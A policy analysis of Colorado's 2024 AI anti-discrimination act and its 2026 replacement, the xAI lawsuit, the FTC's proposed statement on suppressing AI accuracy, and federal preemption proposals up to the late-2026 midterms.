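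The lender needed a risk-management programme and had to assess the software at least once a year, and again within 90 days of any major change. If it had approved 600 of its last 1,000 white applicants and 450 of its last 1,000 Black applicants, the Black approval rate would have been 75% of the white rate. An honest assessment would have had to address that gap, perhaps by testing whether the software predicted repayment nearly as well without the college data. But the lender might not have known about the gap, because federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race on such applications. To find it, the lender would have had to estimate race from names and addresses, a method Colorado once proposed for life insurers.

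Rosa would have learned before the decision that the lender used AI. After refusing her, the lender would have had to tell her the main reasons, how much the score contributed, and what types of data the program used and where they came from. She could have corrected mistakes in the data and appealed, to a human reviewer if technically feasible.

Only the attorney general could enforce Colorado's act, so individuals could not sue under it. Violations fell under the state's consumer-protection law, which allows penalties of up to $20,000 each. A company had a defence if it found and fixed a violation through its own testing, an internal review or user feedback, and otherwise followed a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as NIST's.

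### Objections, a delay and a lawsuit

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but attached a letter listing his reservations. He worried about the burden on technology companies, noted that the act regulated results regardless of intent, and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect. He also hoped that Congress would set a national rule. Businesses criticised the breadth of the risk-management duties and the impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from both requirements but had no similar exemption for small developers.

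Legislators failed to agree on a revision in the spring of 2025. That August they moved the starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

On April 9, 2026, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on six constitutional claims (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*, 2026). The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The same afternoon, Weiser and xAI told the court that he had agreed not to enforce the act for now. Within hours, Chief Judge Daniel Domenico approved that agreement, allowed the department to join and suspended the case's deadlines (Cole, *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law as Weiser agrees*).

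Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It had broad support from both parties, and legislators had been working on a revision since 2024 (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). The lawsuit may have sped up the change, but it doesn't fully explain it.

As written, most of the new act, including its repeal of the old one, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the 2024 duties appear to have taken legal effect on June 30, 2026. But Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce them that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Nobody else had the power to enforce them.

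### The constitutional arguments

The Justice Department claimed that the 2024 act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in two ways. The department repeated the administration's general argument that a duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact makes companies consider race and sex. Colorado's best answer is that Rosa's lender, like the warehouse company, could treat everyone alike by dropping the college data for every applicant. The Supreme Court has also never held disparate-impact liability unconstitutional, though in 2015 it warned against remedies that amount to racial quotas.

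The department's other objection was that the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted the use of AI solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The department said this excused discrimination in favour of some groups. Since the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023, states have had great difficulty defending racial preferences on grounds of diversity or historical redress. Colorado could reply that widening a pool is different from choosing who gets the job. The exemption also removed liability only under this act, so an employer that preferred applicants by race would still break Title VII. Even so, this was the act's weakest provision, though a court could probably have struck it out and left the rest in force.

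xAI relied heavily on the First Amendment as well. It argued that developing an AI model is expressive, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, and that Colorado was making developers give up objectivity to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. Its most helpful precedent comes from Colorado itself. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the state could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples.

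But a wedding site carries a message to the public, while a lender uses Rosa's score to decide whether to lend to her. The Supreme Court has long treated discrimination in such decisions as conduct that governments may forbid, even when it involves words. In 2006 it gave the example of an employer that has to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". The 2024 act's duties to prevent discrimination also applied only to systems that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one, so they would not have covered Grok's answers to ordinary questions about race or history. For that use, the company only had to tell consumers they were dealing with AI, unless that was obvious.

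The duty to publish a statement about managing discrimination risks was easier to challenge because the lenient *Zauderer* test applies only to disclosures of uncontroversial facts.

xAI also brought a claim under the Commerce Clause. A developer in California might have to change a product it sells everywhere because of Colorado's rule. The pork producers in *Ross* had much the same complaint and lost, and Colorado's act likewise treated local and outside companies alike.

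The Due Process Clause requires a law to be clear enough for people to follow. Courts have applied the broad phrase "reasonable care" in negligence cases for well over a century, and the act listed steps that earned a presumption of compliance. The meaning of "unlawful" impact was more open to a vagueness challenge. The attorney general could have clarified the act with regulations, but a developer designing a product before then would have had little guidance.

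### Old duties and new

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the term "algorithmic discrimination" and the duty of care that went with it. It regulates "automated decision-making technology" that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision, for instance by scoring or ranking people.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Areas covered | Eight, including legal services | Seven, without legal services; housing means the sale or lease of homes in Colorado |
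| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| What developers tell deployers | Training data, uses, limits, how they tested for bias and reduced it | Training data, uses, known limits and risks, instructions for human review |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Deployers' internal checks | Risk-management programme, yearly impact assessment | None, but they must keep compliance records for three years |
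| Notice before a decision | Normally given directly to the person | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Notice after a refusal | Main reasons, AI's contribution, types and sources of data | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the software's role; details of the data on request |
| Correction and appeal | Correction of wrong data; human review if technically feasible | Correction of wrong data; human review if commercially reasonable |
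| Enforcement | Attorney general only; a defence for companies that fix problems they find | Attorney general only; usually 60 days to fix a violation, until 2030 |

The new act is stronger than the 2024 act in a few respects. The 2024 act did not define human review, while the new one requires a trained reviewer who looks at the underlying evidence, has authority to overturn the decision and does not simply defer to the software. The new act also states that a developer can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws when a customer uses its product as intended, and it requires courts to divide the fault between the developer and the customer. By contrast, Workday spent its first year in court arguing that the federal statutes did not cover it. Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately, because the act voids clauses in which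 one company agrees to pay for the other's discrimination.

Some companies have few or no duties under the act. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on outside data and algorithms comply with the act, except in decisions about their own workers. Most health-care providers only have to give patients a general notice. The act also largely exempts companies that make general-purpose chatbots, if they forbid customers to use them for consequential decisions and don't market them for that purpose.

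That last exclusion could make the new act harder for xAI to challenge. xAI would also need different arguments, because the act no longer contains the duty to prevent disparate impact or the diversity exemption. The notices are mostly factual, so they should be easier to defend under *Zauderer* than the old public statements would have been. When the act passed, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) cautioned that xAI's pending case could still delay the January start.

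The attorney general must adopt rules on the notices, corrections and human review by January 1, 2027, the day companies have to start complying. He must first take written comments and hold at least one public hearing. Companies may therefore have to design their notices before they know exactly what the notices must contain. The attorney general may also clarify when software "materially influences" a decision. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for all of this work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

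### What a notice can do for Rosa

Under the new act, Rosa's lender tells her that a program scored her and how the score affected the refusal. She can ask which types of data it used. If the program lists the wrong college for her, she can have it corrected, and a person may then approve the loan. This is a real remedy for people whom software rejects because of an error. The act helps job applicants most, because they usually aren't told why a hiring program screened them out. Federal law already requires lenders to give rejected borrowers the main reasons, and that notice can also serve as the one Colorado requires if it contains the necessary information.

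But if the college is right, Rosa has nothing to correct, because the act doesn't let her correct a score or a prediction. She also can't tell from her notice whether the lender approves 45 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white ones, because she would get the same notice if the rates were equal. Only someone who can compare thousands of applications can see that pattern, and the new act doesn't require the lender to look for it. A human reviewer who reconsiders one file at a time may miss it too.

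Businesses can fairly defend the change. The lender is still liable if it breaks discrimination law, so it has a reason to test its software without being ordered to, and it no longer has to write a yearly assessment for software that has caused no trouble. The new act also states that neither using such software nor complying with the act excuses discrimination. But this defence depends on somebody being able to bring a discrimination case. Rosa would have to suspect bias, find a lawyer and obtain the lender's data. The notice helps a little by giving her the name of the program and its developer if she asks. Under the 2024 act, the attorney general could have demanded the lender's own assessment before anyone sued.

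### The FTC's theory of deception

In addition to the lawsuit, the federal government acted through the FTC. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws told the agency to explain when the federal ban on deception displaces state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" (Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026). In response, the commission voted 2–0 on July 1, 2026, to propose its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

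The FTC reasons that AI companies lead customers to expect objective and accurate results, so a company that secretly steers its system towards another goal may deceive them in violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the FTC says this is true even if the company is trying to comply with a state law, and names Colorado's revised act as an example. A state law that forces such steering is, in the FTC's words, "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

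Suppose the developer of Rosa's program gives the college data less weight because it fears liability in Colorado, and the program predicts repayment slightly less accurately as a result. On the FTC's theory, the developer may deceive lenders if it doesn't tell them about the change. If Colorado law required the change, federal law would override that requirement.

The theory holds for false advertising. Sayyed (2026), writing for the think tank TechFreedom, agrees with the commission that AI products have no exemption from Section 5, and cites earlier cases over false claims about AI, including the one against IntelliVision. If the developer advertised the most accurate repayment scores on the market while deliberately selling less accurate ones, it would mislead its customers, and a state law would be a weak defense. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of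 Accuracy in Artificial* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, adds that people now rely on AI for financial, legal and medical help, so its integrity is a consumer protection issue. A state that ordered companies to distort their results and forbade them to tell anyone would create a real conflict with Section 5.

### Can a policy statement displace state law?

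Colorado's 2026 act doesn't require anyone to change a score, and it makes companies disclose more about their software. The FTC's best reply is that the act confirms developers' liability under state discrimination law, which puts pressure on them to adjust their products. But Title VII puts the same kind of pressure on them. If an employer deceives people by dropping a variable to avoid disparate impact under Colorado law, it also deceives them by dropping one to comply with Title VII, and Congress can hardly have meant the FTC Act to forbid something that Title VII may require.

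The commission also describes how to obey both laws. A company can avoid deceiving customers by making clear that its system pursues goals other than those they expect. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) says this disclosure would have to be repeated and conspicuous. It might reduce the developer's sales, but courts find this kind of conflict when a company can't comply with both laws, and here it can. The FTC would then have to argue that Colorado's law obstructs the purpose of the FTC Act. That argument is difficult too, because the act has no general clause displacing state law and the commission itself encouraged states to pass their own consumer statutes.

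BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can issue. Under *Wyeth*, courts don't have to defer to an agency's view that federal law displaces state law. The FTC did invite public comment, until July 31, 2026, which the FDA had failed to do in *Wyeth*. But the statement would not become a regulation even if the FTC adopted it in final form, and a judge would still decide independently whether Colorado's act conflicts with Section 5.

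EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) also argues that Congress must legislate if the federal government wants to displace state AI laws. EPIC reverses the theory too, arguing that a company that breaks a state's AI law is more likely to deceive consumers than one that obeys it. Whether that is true depends on the law. A lender that hides its use of software from Rosa might well mislead her, but a company that is late with an impact assessment would not deceive anyone by being late.

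### Who decides what is accurate?

The FTC's theory also assumes that someone can say what the accurate output would have been. This is possible for a loan score, at least for people who get loans, because the lender later learns whether they repaid. It is harder for other uses. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) accepts that accuracy is easy to define for software that makes medical diagnoses, but argues that the concept is vague for software that judges job applicants and incoherent for a chatbot as a whole. Developers have to train a chatbot to prefer some answers to others before it is useful, so it has no neutral original state for the FTC to restore.

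Reducing bias doesn't always reduce accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the commission of assuming that it does. The warehouse company's hiring program, for instance, may improve when the developer removes its preference for unbroken work records. When accuracy does fall, a company can measure the loss and tell its customers.

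Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also think the proposal violates the First Amendment. They object that the FTC singles out one side of a political debate, since its examples of distortion include training a model to correct "historical injustices" or to pursue "equity". They warn that a later commission could use the same power against chatbots whose answers on climate or vaccines it disliked. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, credit the FTC with drawing attention to free-speech problems in state AI laws, but also examine how federal regulators affect expression when they decide which models are accurate.

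This objection is a problem for the administration, which is supporting xAI in court. If building a model is protected expression, as xAI says, the First Amendment limits the FTC as well as Colorado. If a model's output is an ordinary product that the government can regulate for accuracy, xAI loses much of its case against the state. The government could avoid the contradiction by limiting the FTC to false statements companies make about their products, but then the theory would no longer apply to a developer that reduces bias and discloses it.

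The proposal can still influence companies that never challenge it in court. EPIC fears that companies will stop complying with state laws to avoid a federal investigation. Ignoring Colorado's act would be a poor way to reduce that risk, because the state's attorney general could then sue. A developer that adjusts its scores is safer if it tells its customers what it changed and how much the change reduced accuracy. That disclosure should satisfy the FTC and would also help a Colorado lender explain the score to Rosa.

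## Proposals to Congress for dividing authority over AI

Congress could displace Colorado's law by statute, which the FTC can't do with a policy statement. Since 2025, members of Congress and the White House have proposed several ways to divide authority over AI, ranging from a ten-year ban on most state AI laws to a bill that would displace only a few rules for the largest developers. None had become law by early December 2026. Whether a state could still ban surveillance pricing or hold employers responsible for biased software depends on a few words in each proposal.

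### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have suspended most state and city AI laws for ten years. It would have barred the enforcement of any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, examined which state laws the bill would have blocked.

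The definition of an automated decision system was very broad, covering any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". Both RealPage's rent recommendation software and a chatbot that gives advice would have met it.

The bill exempted laws that make AI easier to adopt and laws that apply equally to AI and everything else. Illinois could therefore have used its ordinary civil-rights act against an employer that rejected older applicants, whether a manager or a program rejected them. But Haykel thought Illinois would probably have lost HB 3773, its statute on AI in hiring, because it singles out AI and makes employers disclose their use of it. He was less sure about Texas's general privacy law, which lets residents opt out of automated profiling, and about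 Maine's limits on face recognition by public officials, which also restrict contracts with outside suppliers.

The House version also exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties, which would have given state legislatures a reason to turn civil rules into criminal ones. The Senate Commerce Committee dropped that exception. Its version would have withheld federal broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI, instead of prohibiting the regulation.

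Senators voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. That November, House Republican leaders considered adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed the bill without it.

### The executive order and the March framework

President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband money left over after they have paid for building networks.

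An executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides the state law, as the Justice Department tried to do in Colorado. The threat to withhold money had a quicker effect. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat influenced Virginia legislators to hold back on AI bills this year, even though the Commerce Department had missed its 90-day deadline for naming the state laws it considers onerous. Until those laws are named, a cautious legislature has to assume that its own bill might be included. A state that lost the money could argue in court that only Congress can attach such a condition to a grant.

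On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework of recommendations for an AI statute. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would stop states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States also could not unduly burden lawful uses of AI, or penalise developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. They could still enforce general child-protection laws.

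The principle about lawful uses would most threaten bans on surveillance pricing. Charging two shoppers different prices is legal in most of the country, so a retailer could call New York City's ban an undue burden on a lawful use. The city would reply that its ban makes the use unlawful. Unless Congress specified whose law determines whether a use is lawful, the question would take years of litigation. The principle about developers could protect a company like Workday when an employer discriminates with the company's software. Colorado's 2026 act, by contrast, can make a developer liable when customers use its product as intended.

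### The June draft: developing a model and using it

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, submit to outside audits and report safety incidents. In return, Congress would have preempted for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

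The savings clauses kept general laws, common-law claims and rules that apply once a model is in use. On that basis, the law firm McGuireWoods advised businesses in *The Great American AI Act* (2026) not to expect much relief, because most state duties on employment, privacy, consumer protection, health care and finance would survive. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) likewise listed civil rights, workplace protections and consumer privacy among the laws the draft would preserve.

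Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks courts would have displaced more than that. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) points to the draft's definition of development, which includes choosing what to train a model for, training or fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is ready for release. He expects judges to look more at what a state law does in practice than at how the legislature worded it. His main precedent is the Supreme Court's 2012 slaughterhouse decision. California had framed part of its rule as a ban on selling certain meat, but the Court treated the ban as a command to slaughterhouses.

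If states may regulate the use of AI but not its development, a state could forbid the warehouse company to use its biased hiring program, which learned to prefer unbroken work records. It could not require the program's developer to leave employment gaps out of the training data. A law that held the developer liable for biased results but didn't mention training would be harder to classify. The developer can fix the results only by retraining the program, so on Bullock's reading a court might strike down that law too.

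Bullock lists Colorado's 2026 act among the laws the draft would almost certainly preempt, and he is probably right about part of it. The act requires developers to describe their training data to customers, and Trahan's office said the draft would preempt California's requirement that developers publish summaries of such data. But most of Colorado's act concerns notices, corrections and appeals after a company has used software on someone. The clause on deployed systems seems to protect those duties, and a court could strike down the developers' duties and leave the rest in force.

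### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two Republicans and two Democrats as cosponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would not apply to an ordinary program for setting rents or screening job applicants.

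The preemption clause, section 9, no longer mentions development in general. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the clause targets frontier-safety statutes in California, New York and Illinois. Because those statutes already exist, a state might argue that the word "new" means Congress blocked only later ones. The bill preserves general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own purchases and use of AI.

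Under the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, but a state could not sue a company over its risk assessments while the US attorney general is suing it for the same violation. If the state had already sued, its case would stop and resume only if the federal case were dismissed "without a binding resolution on the merits". Trahan's office had described the similar arrangement in the June draft as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers", which would keep the federal government from becoming a single point of failure. The bill's limits on state lawsuits leave the states in a weaker position than that description suggests.

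In the RealPage litigation, the states continued their case after the Justice Department settled. A final federal settlement might well have ended that case under a rule like the FRONTIER Act's. The bill wouldn't affect antitrust suits, but Congress could easily copy its enforcement section if it wanted national rules on pricing or hiring.

### What each text would leave in force

No court has interpreted these clauses, so the table gives the likeliest result from their wording.

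| | Surveillance-pricing ban | Biometric-consent law | Drone-warrant law | Hiring-bias law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium (House version) | Probably falls | Uncertain | Probably survives | Probably falls if it singles out AI |
| Executive Order 14365 | Survives, but could cost the state broadband money | Survives, with the same risk | Survives | Survives, but is a likely target for a federal lawsuit |
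| March 2026 framework, if enacted | At risk as a burden on a lawful use | Uncertain | Probably survives | Uncertain for employers, at risk for developers |
| June 2026 draft | Survives | Probably survives | Survives | Survives for employers, at risk for developers |
| FRONTIER Act | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The Illinois biometric act is hard to classify because it never mentions AI. It covers thumb scanners on time clocks as well as face recognition, which makes it look like a general law. But it also regulates how companies handle the data that face-recognition software needs, and the moratorium expressly covered rules on data handling. Under the June draft, a developer could argue that by requiring consent for the use of people's faces, Illinois was regulating how it trained its software. Illinois could answer that it requires the same consent from companies that don't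 develop AI, such as hamburger chains.

Congress would have trouble preempting a state law that requires police to get a warrant before using drones. Minnesota's limits on police drones, for example, govern the state's own officers, and under *Murphy*, a federal statute can preempt state law only if it regulates private parties.

Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, proposed that Congress preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing and algorithmic discrimination while setting transparency rules for frontier developers. States would have lost authority over two of the practices on which they have acted most. The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law only on frontier safety, and would put a federal rule in its place.

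### A floor, and who measures it

On November 19, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Trahan published a new summary that calls for "floor preemption". According to Broadband Breakfast, the federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. It would then work much as Title VII does for employment, but it would cover only catastrophic risk and set no minimum for pricing, face recognition or hiring.

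A national minimum is hard to apply to AI laws because their protections can seldom be measured by one number, as a factory's emissions can. The Illinois biometric act lets individuals sue, while the Texas one allows larger penalties but leaves enforcement to the attorney general. If Congress adopted the Texas rule as the national minimum, lawyers could argue for years about whether the Illinois law exceeded it.

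Congress could reduce the problem by having courts compare state and federal law one provision at a time. A state's shorter deadline for reporting incidents would then survive even if its penalties were lower than the federal ones. Federal health-privacy law does roughly this by preserving "more stringent" state rules, which its regulations say include those that set tighter limits on disclosure or give patients better access to their own records. But a company would have to find the strictest provision on each point across several laws, which is the burden that supporters of preemption want to remove.

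Someone also has to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. A federal agency could decide quickly and for the whole country, but an administration hostile to state AI laws could find that very few of them were more protective. Judges are more independent, but different courts may disagree, and a company wouldn't know which law applied until the courts had decided. The safest wording would probably let a state law stand unless a company can't obey both it and the federal law. Nobody would then have to rank the laws. A weaker state law would stay on the books, but it would do no harm because the federal minimum would still apply.

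### One national standard, and the cost of fifty

Supporters of a single standard argue that AI companies sell the same product everywhere and shouldn't need a different version for each state. Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and his executive order called for a light national rule in place of "50 discordant State ones" (both quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Londono (2026) responds to a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington State Democrat, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*. Writing for the Cato Institute, he argues that earlier digital technologies have shown "a regulatory patchwork is costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Even Haykel, who opposed the moratorium, accepts that preemption could spare start-ups high compliance costs.

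The variety and the strictness of state laws each add to the cost of compliance. Suppose a company with twenty employees sells hiring software in thirty states, all of which require a yearly bias test. One test costs $60,000 and satisfies every state, but a lawyer charges $4,000 per state to check the local rules, or $120,000 in total. Under one national law with the same duty, the company would pay $64,000 instead of $180,000. That saving would be large for a small firm but trivial for Workday. A national law that required no test would save the company the other $60,000 too, but that saving would come from weaker protection, not uniformity.

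Estimates of the national cost rarely separate the two. In the best-known estimate, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours preemption, calculated in 2022 that fifty different state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. The figure is a projection, since only three states had passed such laws at the time. Nobody has published a comparable figure for state AI laws.

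Uniform rules can also burden companies. The European Union's privacy regulation took effect in all its member states in 2018. The economist Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared around that time, and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Probably no one missed some of those apps, but the effect was large even though companies had only one set of rules to follow.

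The argument for a national definition is stronger for surveillance pricing than for hiring, because state and city pricing laws allow different discounts, while state hiring laws are easier to combine. Congress could define surveillance pricing and still let states ban it.

### Federal rules for developers, state rules for users

Obernolte and Trahan divide authority this way partly because a developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so a state that regulates the training changes the product for everyone. Trahan's office argued that rules on transparency and auditing "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level".

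Bullock also argues that the federal government is better equipped to oversee auditors. An Illinois law requires frontier developers to hire auditors, but it gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Because developers choose and pay their own auditors, he expects auditors to compete by causing as little trouble as possible. A federal agency could license auditors and ban conflicts of interest. He thinks the Illinois government has "only a small fraction of the capacity" for such work that the federal government has. He still opposed the June draft as written, because he thought its broad preemption would do more harm than its safety rules would do good.

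Companies can often vary how a product is used from state to state, as Amazon did with its Ring doorbells, but training a separate version of a model for Illinois would cost far more. After *Ross*, courts are unlikely to strike down a state law because of its effects in other states, so Congress would have to act if it objected to California setting the rules for everyone's models.

The division between development and deployment suits catastrophic risks better than bias. A model that helps someone build a weapon is as dangerous in Ohio as in California, and states have little local knowledge to add. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, asks where the line should fall. For bias there may be no good answer, because a hiring program that becomes biased in training harms applicants when employers use it. A state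 confined to regulating employers could forbid them to use the program but could not make the vendor tell them what was wrong with it, and in the Workday case the vendor holds most of the evidence.

### State primacy and what experiments have taught

State officials of both parties have opposed nearly every version of preemption. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress against the 2025 moratorium, and 36 signed another letter that November when House leaders revived the idea. In June 2026, more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent) asked Congress to remove preemption from Obernolte and Trahan's plan. They warned that a freeze would limit what they could do while AI was advancing quickly, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

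Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the states' minimum protections "into a federal ceiling". In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), he called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" during two decades in which Congress had stalled. Bullock worried most about the laws that the draft would stop states from passing in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be clearer than they are now.

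Data breach notification laws are the best measured example of a successful state experiment. California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when their data had been stolen, and by 2018 every state had one. Because the states acted in different years, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare states that had a law with those that didn't. They estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent. A single national law with one starting date would not have allowed this comparison. The benefit was modest, though, and companies still have to deal with fifty notification laws.

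The frontier-safety laws have also been useful because Congress could see rules that already applied to developers before it wrote its own. Bullock found that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's statute.

But legislators can learn how well a law works only if it takes effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 act before enforcing it, so there is no evidence on whether yearly impact assessments would have reduced discrimination or what they would have cost. New York City did put its audit law into effect, and few employers published an audit, a result that legislators elsewhere can learn from. The states' case would be stronger if more of them paid for an evaluation when they passed a law.

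### A civil-rights floor and the risk of an empty ceiling

The Center for American Progress (2025) wants Congress to set "a strong federal floor of protections" that bans the most dangerous uses of AI and preserves state authority. Title VII is the best precedent for this position. Such a floor would help workers in states without an AI law and would not weaken protections for workers in states that have one, such as Illinois. Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, first introduced in 2024, would move toward such a floor by banning discriminatory algorithms in decisions such as hiring and lending and by letting individuals sue.

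Supporters of a floor fear that Congress will instead remove state protections and put little in their place. In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), Public Citizen called the June draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" and objected that it left oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

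The moratorium failed that test because it contained no federal rules to replace the state laws it suspended. The June draft passed it on frontier safety, where it offered stronger audits than any state had, but failed on some other subjects. California requires large AI companies to mark images, audio and video that their systems generate, and the draft would have replaced part of that requirement with voluntary federal standards. It would also have ended California's requirement that smaller developers summarise their training data. There may be good reasons to drop both rules, since small developers have few staff to spare for paperwork, but the public would have received nothing equivalent.

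Airline passengers have had a similar problem since 1978, because no state can act on fares if the Department of Transportation doesn't.

A federal floor protects people only as far as someone enforces it. Now that the EEOC has pulled back from disparate-impact cases, workers depend on private suits and state laws, and a civil-rights floor for AI would need to allow both. Congress would also have to decide whether unequal results without intent count as discrimination, which is the question the administration and the civil-rights groups disagree on most.

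### After the midterms

Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). The FRONTIER Act lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if they want to continue.

The new Democratic majority is divided over AI legislation. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the June proposals already showed some Democrats seeking compromise with Republicans and others preferring sweeping rules. The House Democrats' commission on AI said the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Axios predicted that if the party won the House, its own framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal as the main bill. Her move to a floor brings her closer to her fellow Democrats, but she may lose Republican support because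 a floor leaves companies with the patchwork of state laws that Obernolte set out to end.

Trump can veto whatever passes, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A broad ban on state AI laws would therefore need many Democratic votes, which looks very unlikely after the 99–1 vote and the change of majority. A broad civil-rights floor would need Trump's signature, and he has ordered his agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules. A narrow agreement on frontier safety has a better chance, because members of both parties have already sponsored one. In an op-ed quoted by DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan wrote that such policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

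None of the bills likely to pass would affect the state laws on pricing, biometrics, drones or hiring. MultiState, which tracks legislation, found that the number of state AI bills was still rising in 2026 despite the executive order, and that the bills had sponsors in both parties. Companies that had been waiting for Congress to relieve them of these state laws will probably have to comply with them for at least two more years.
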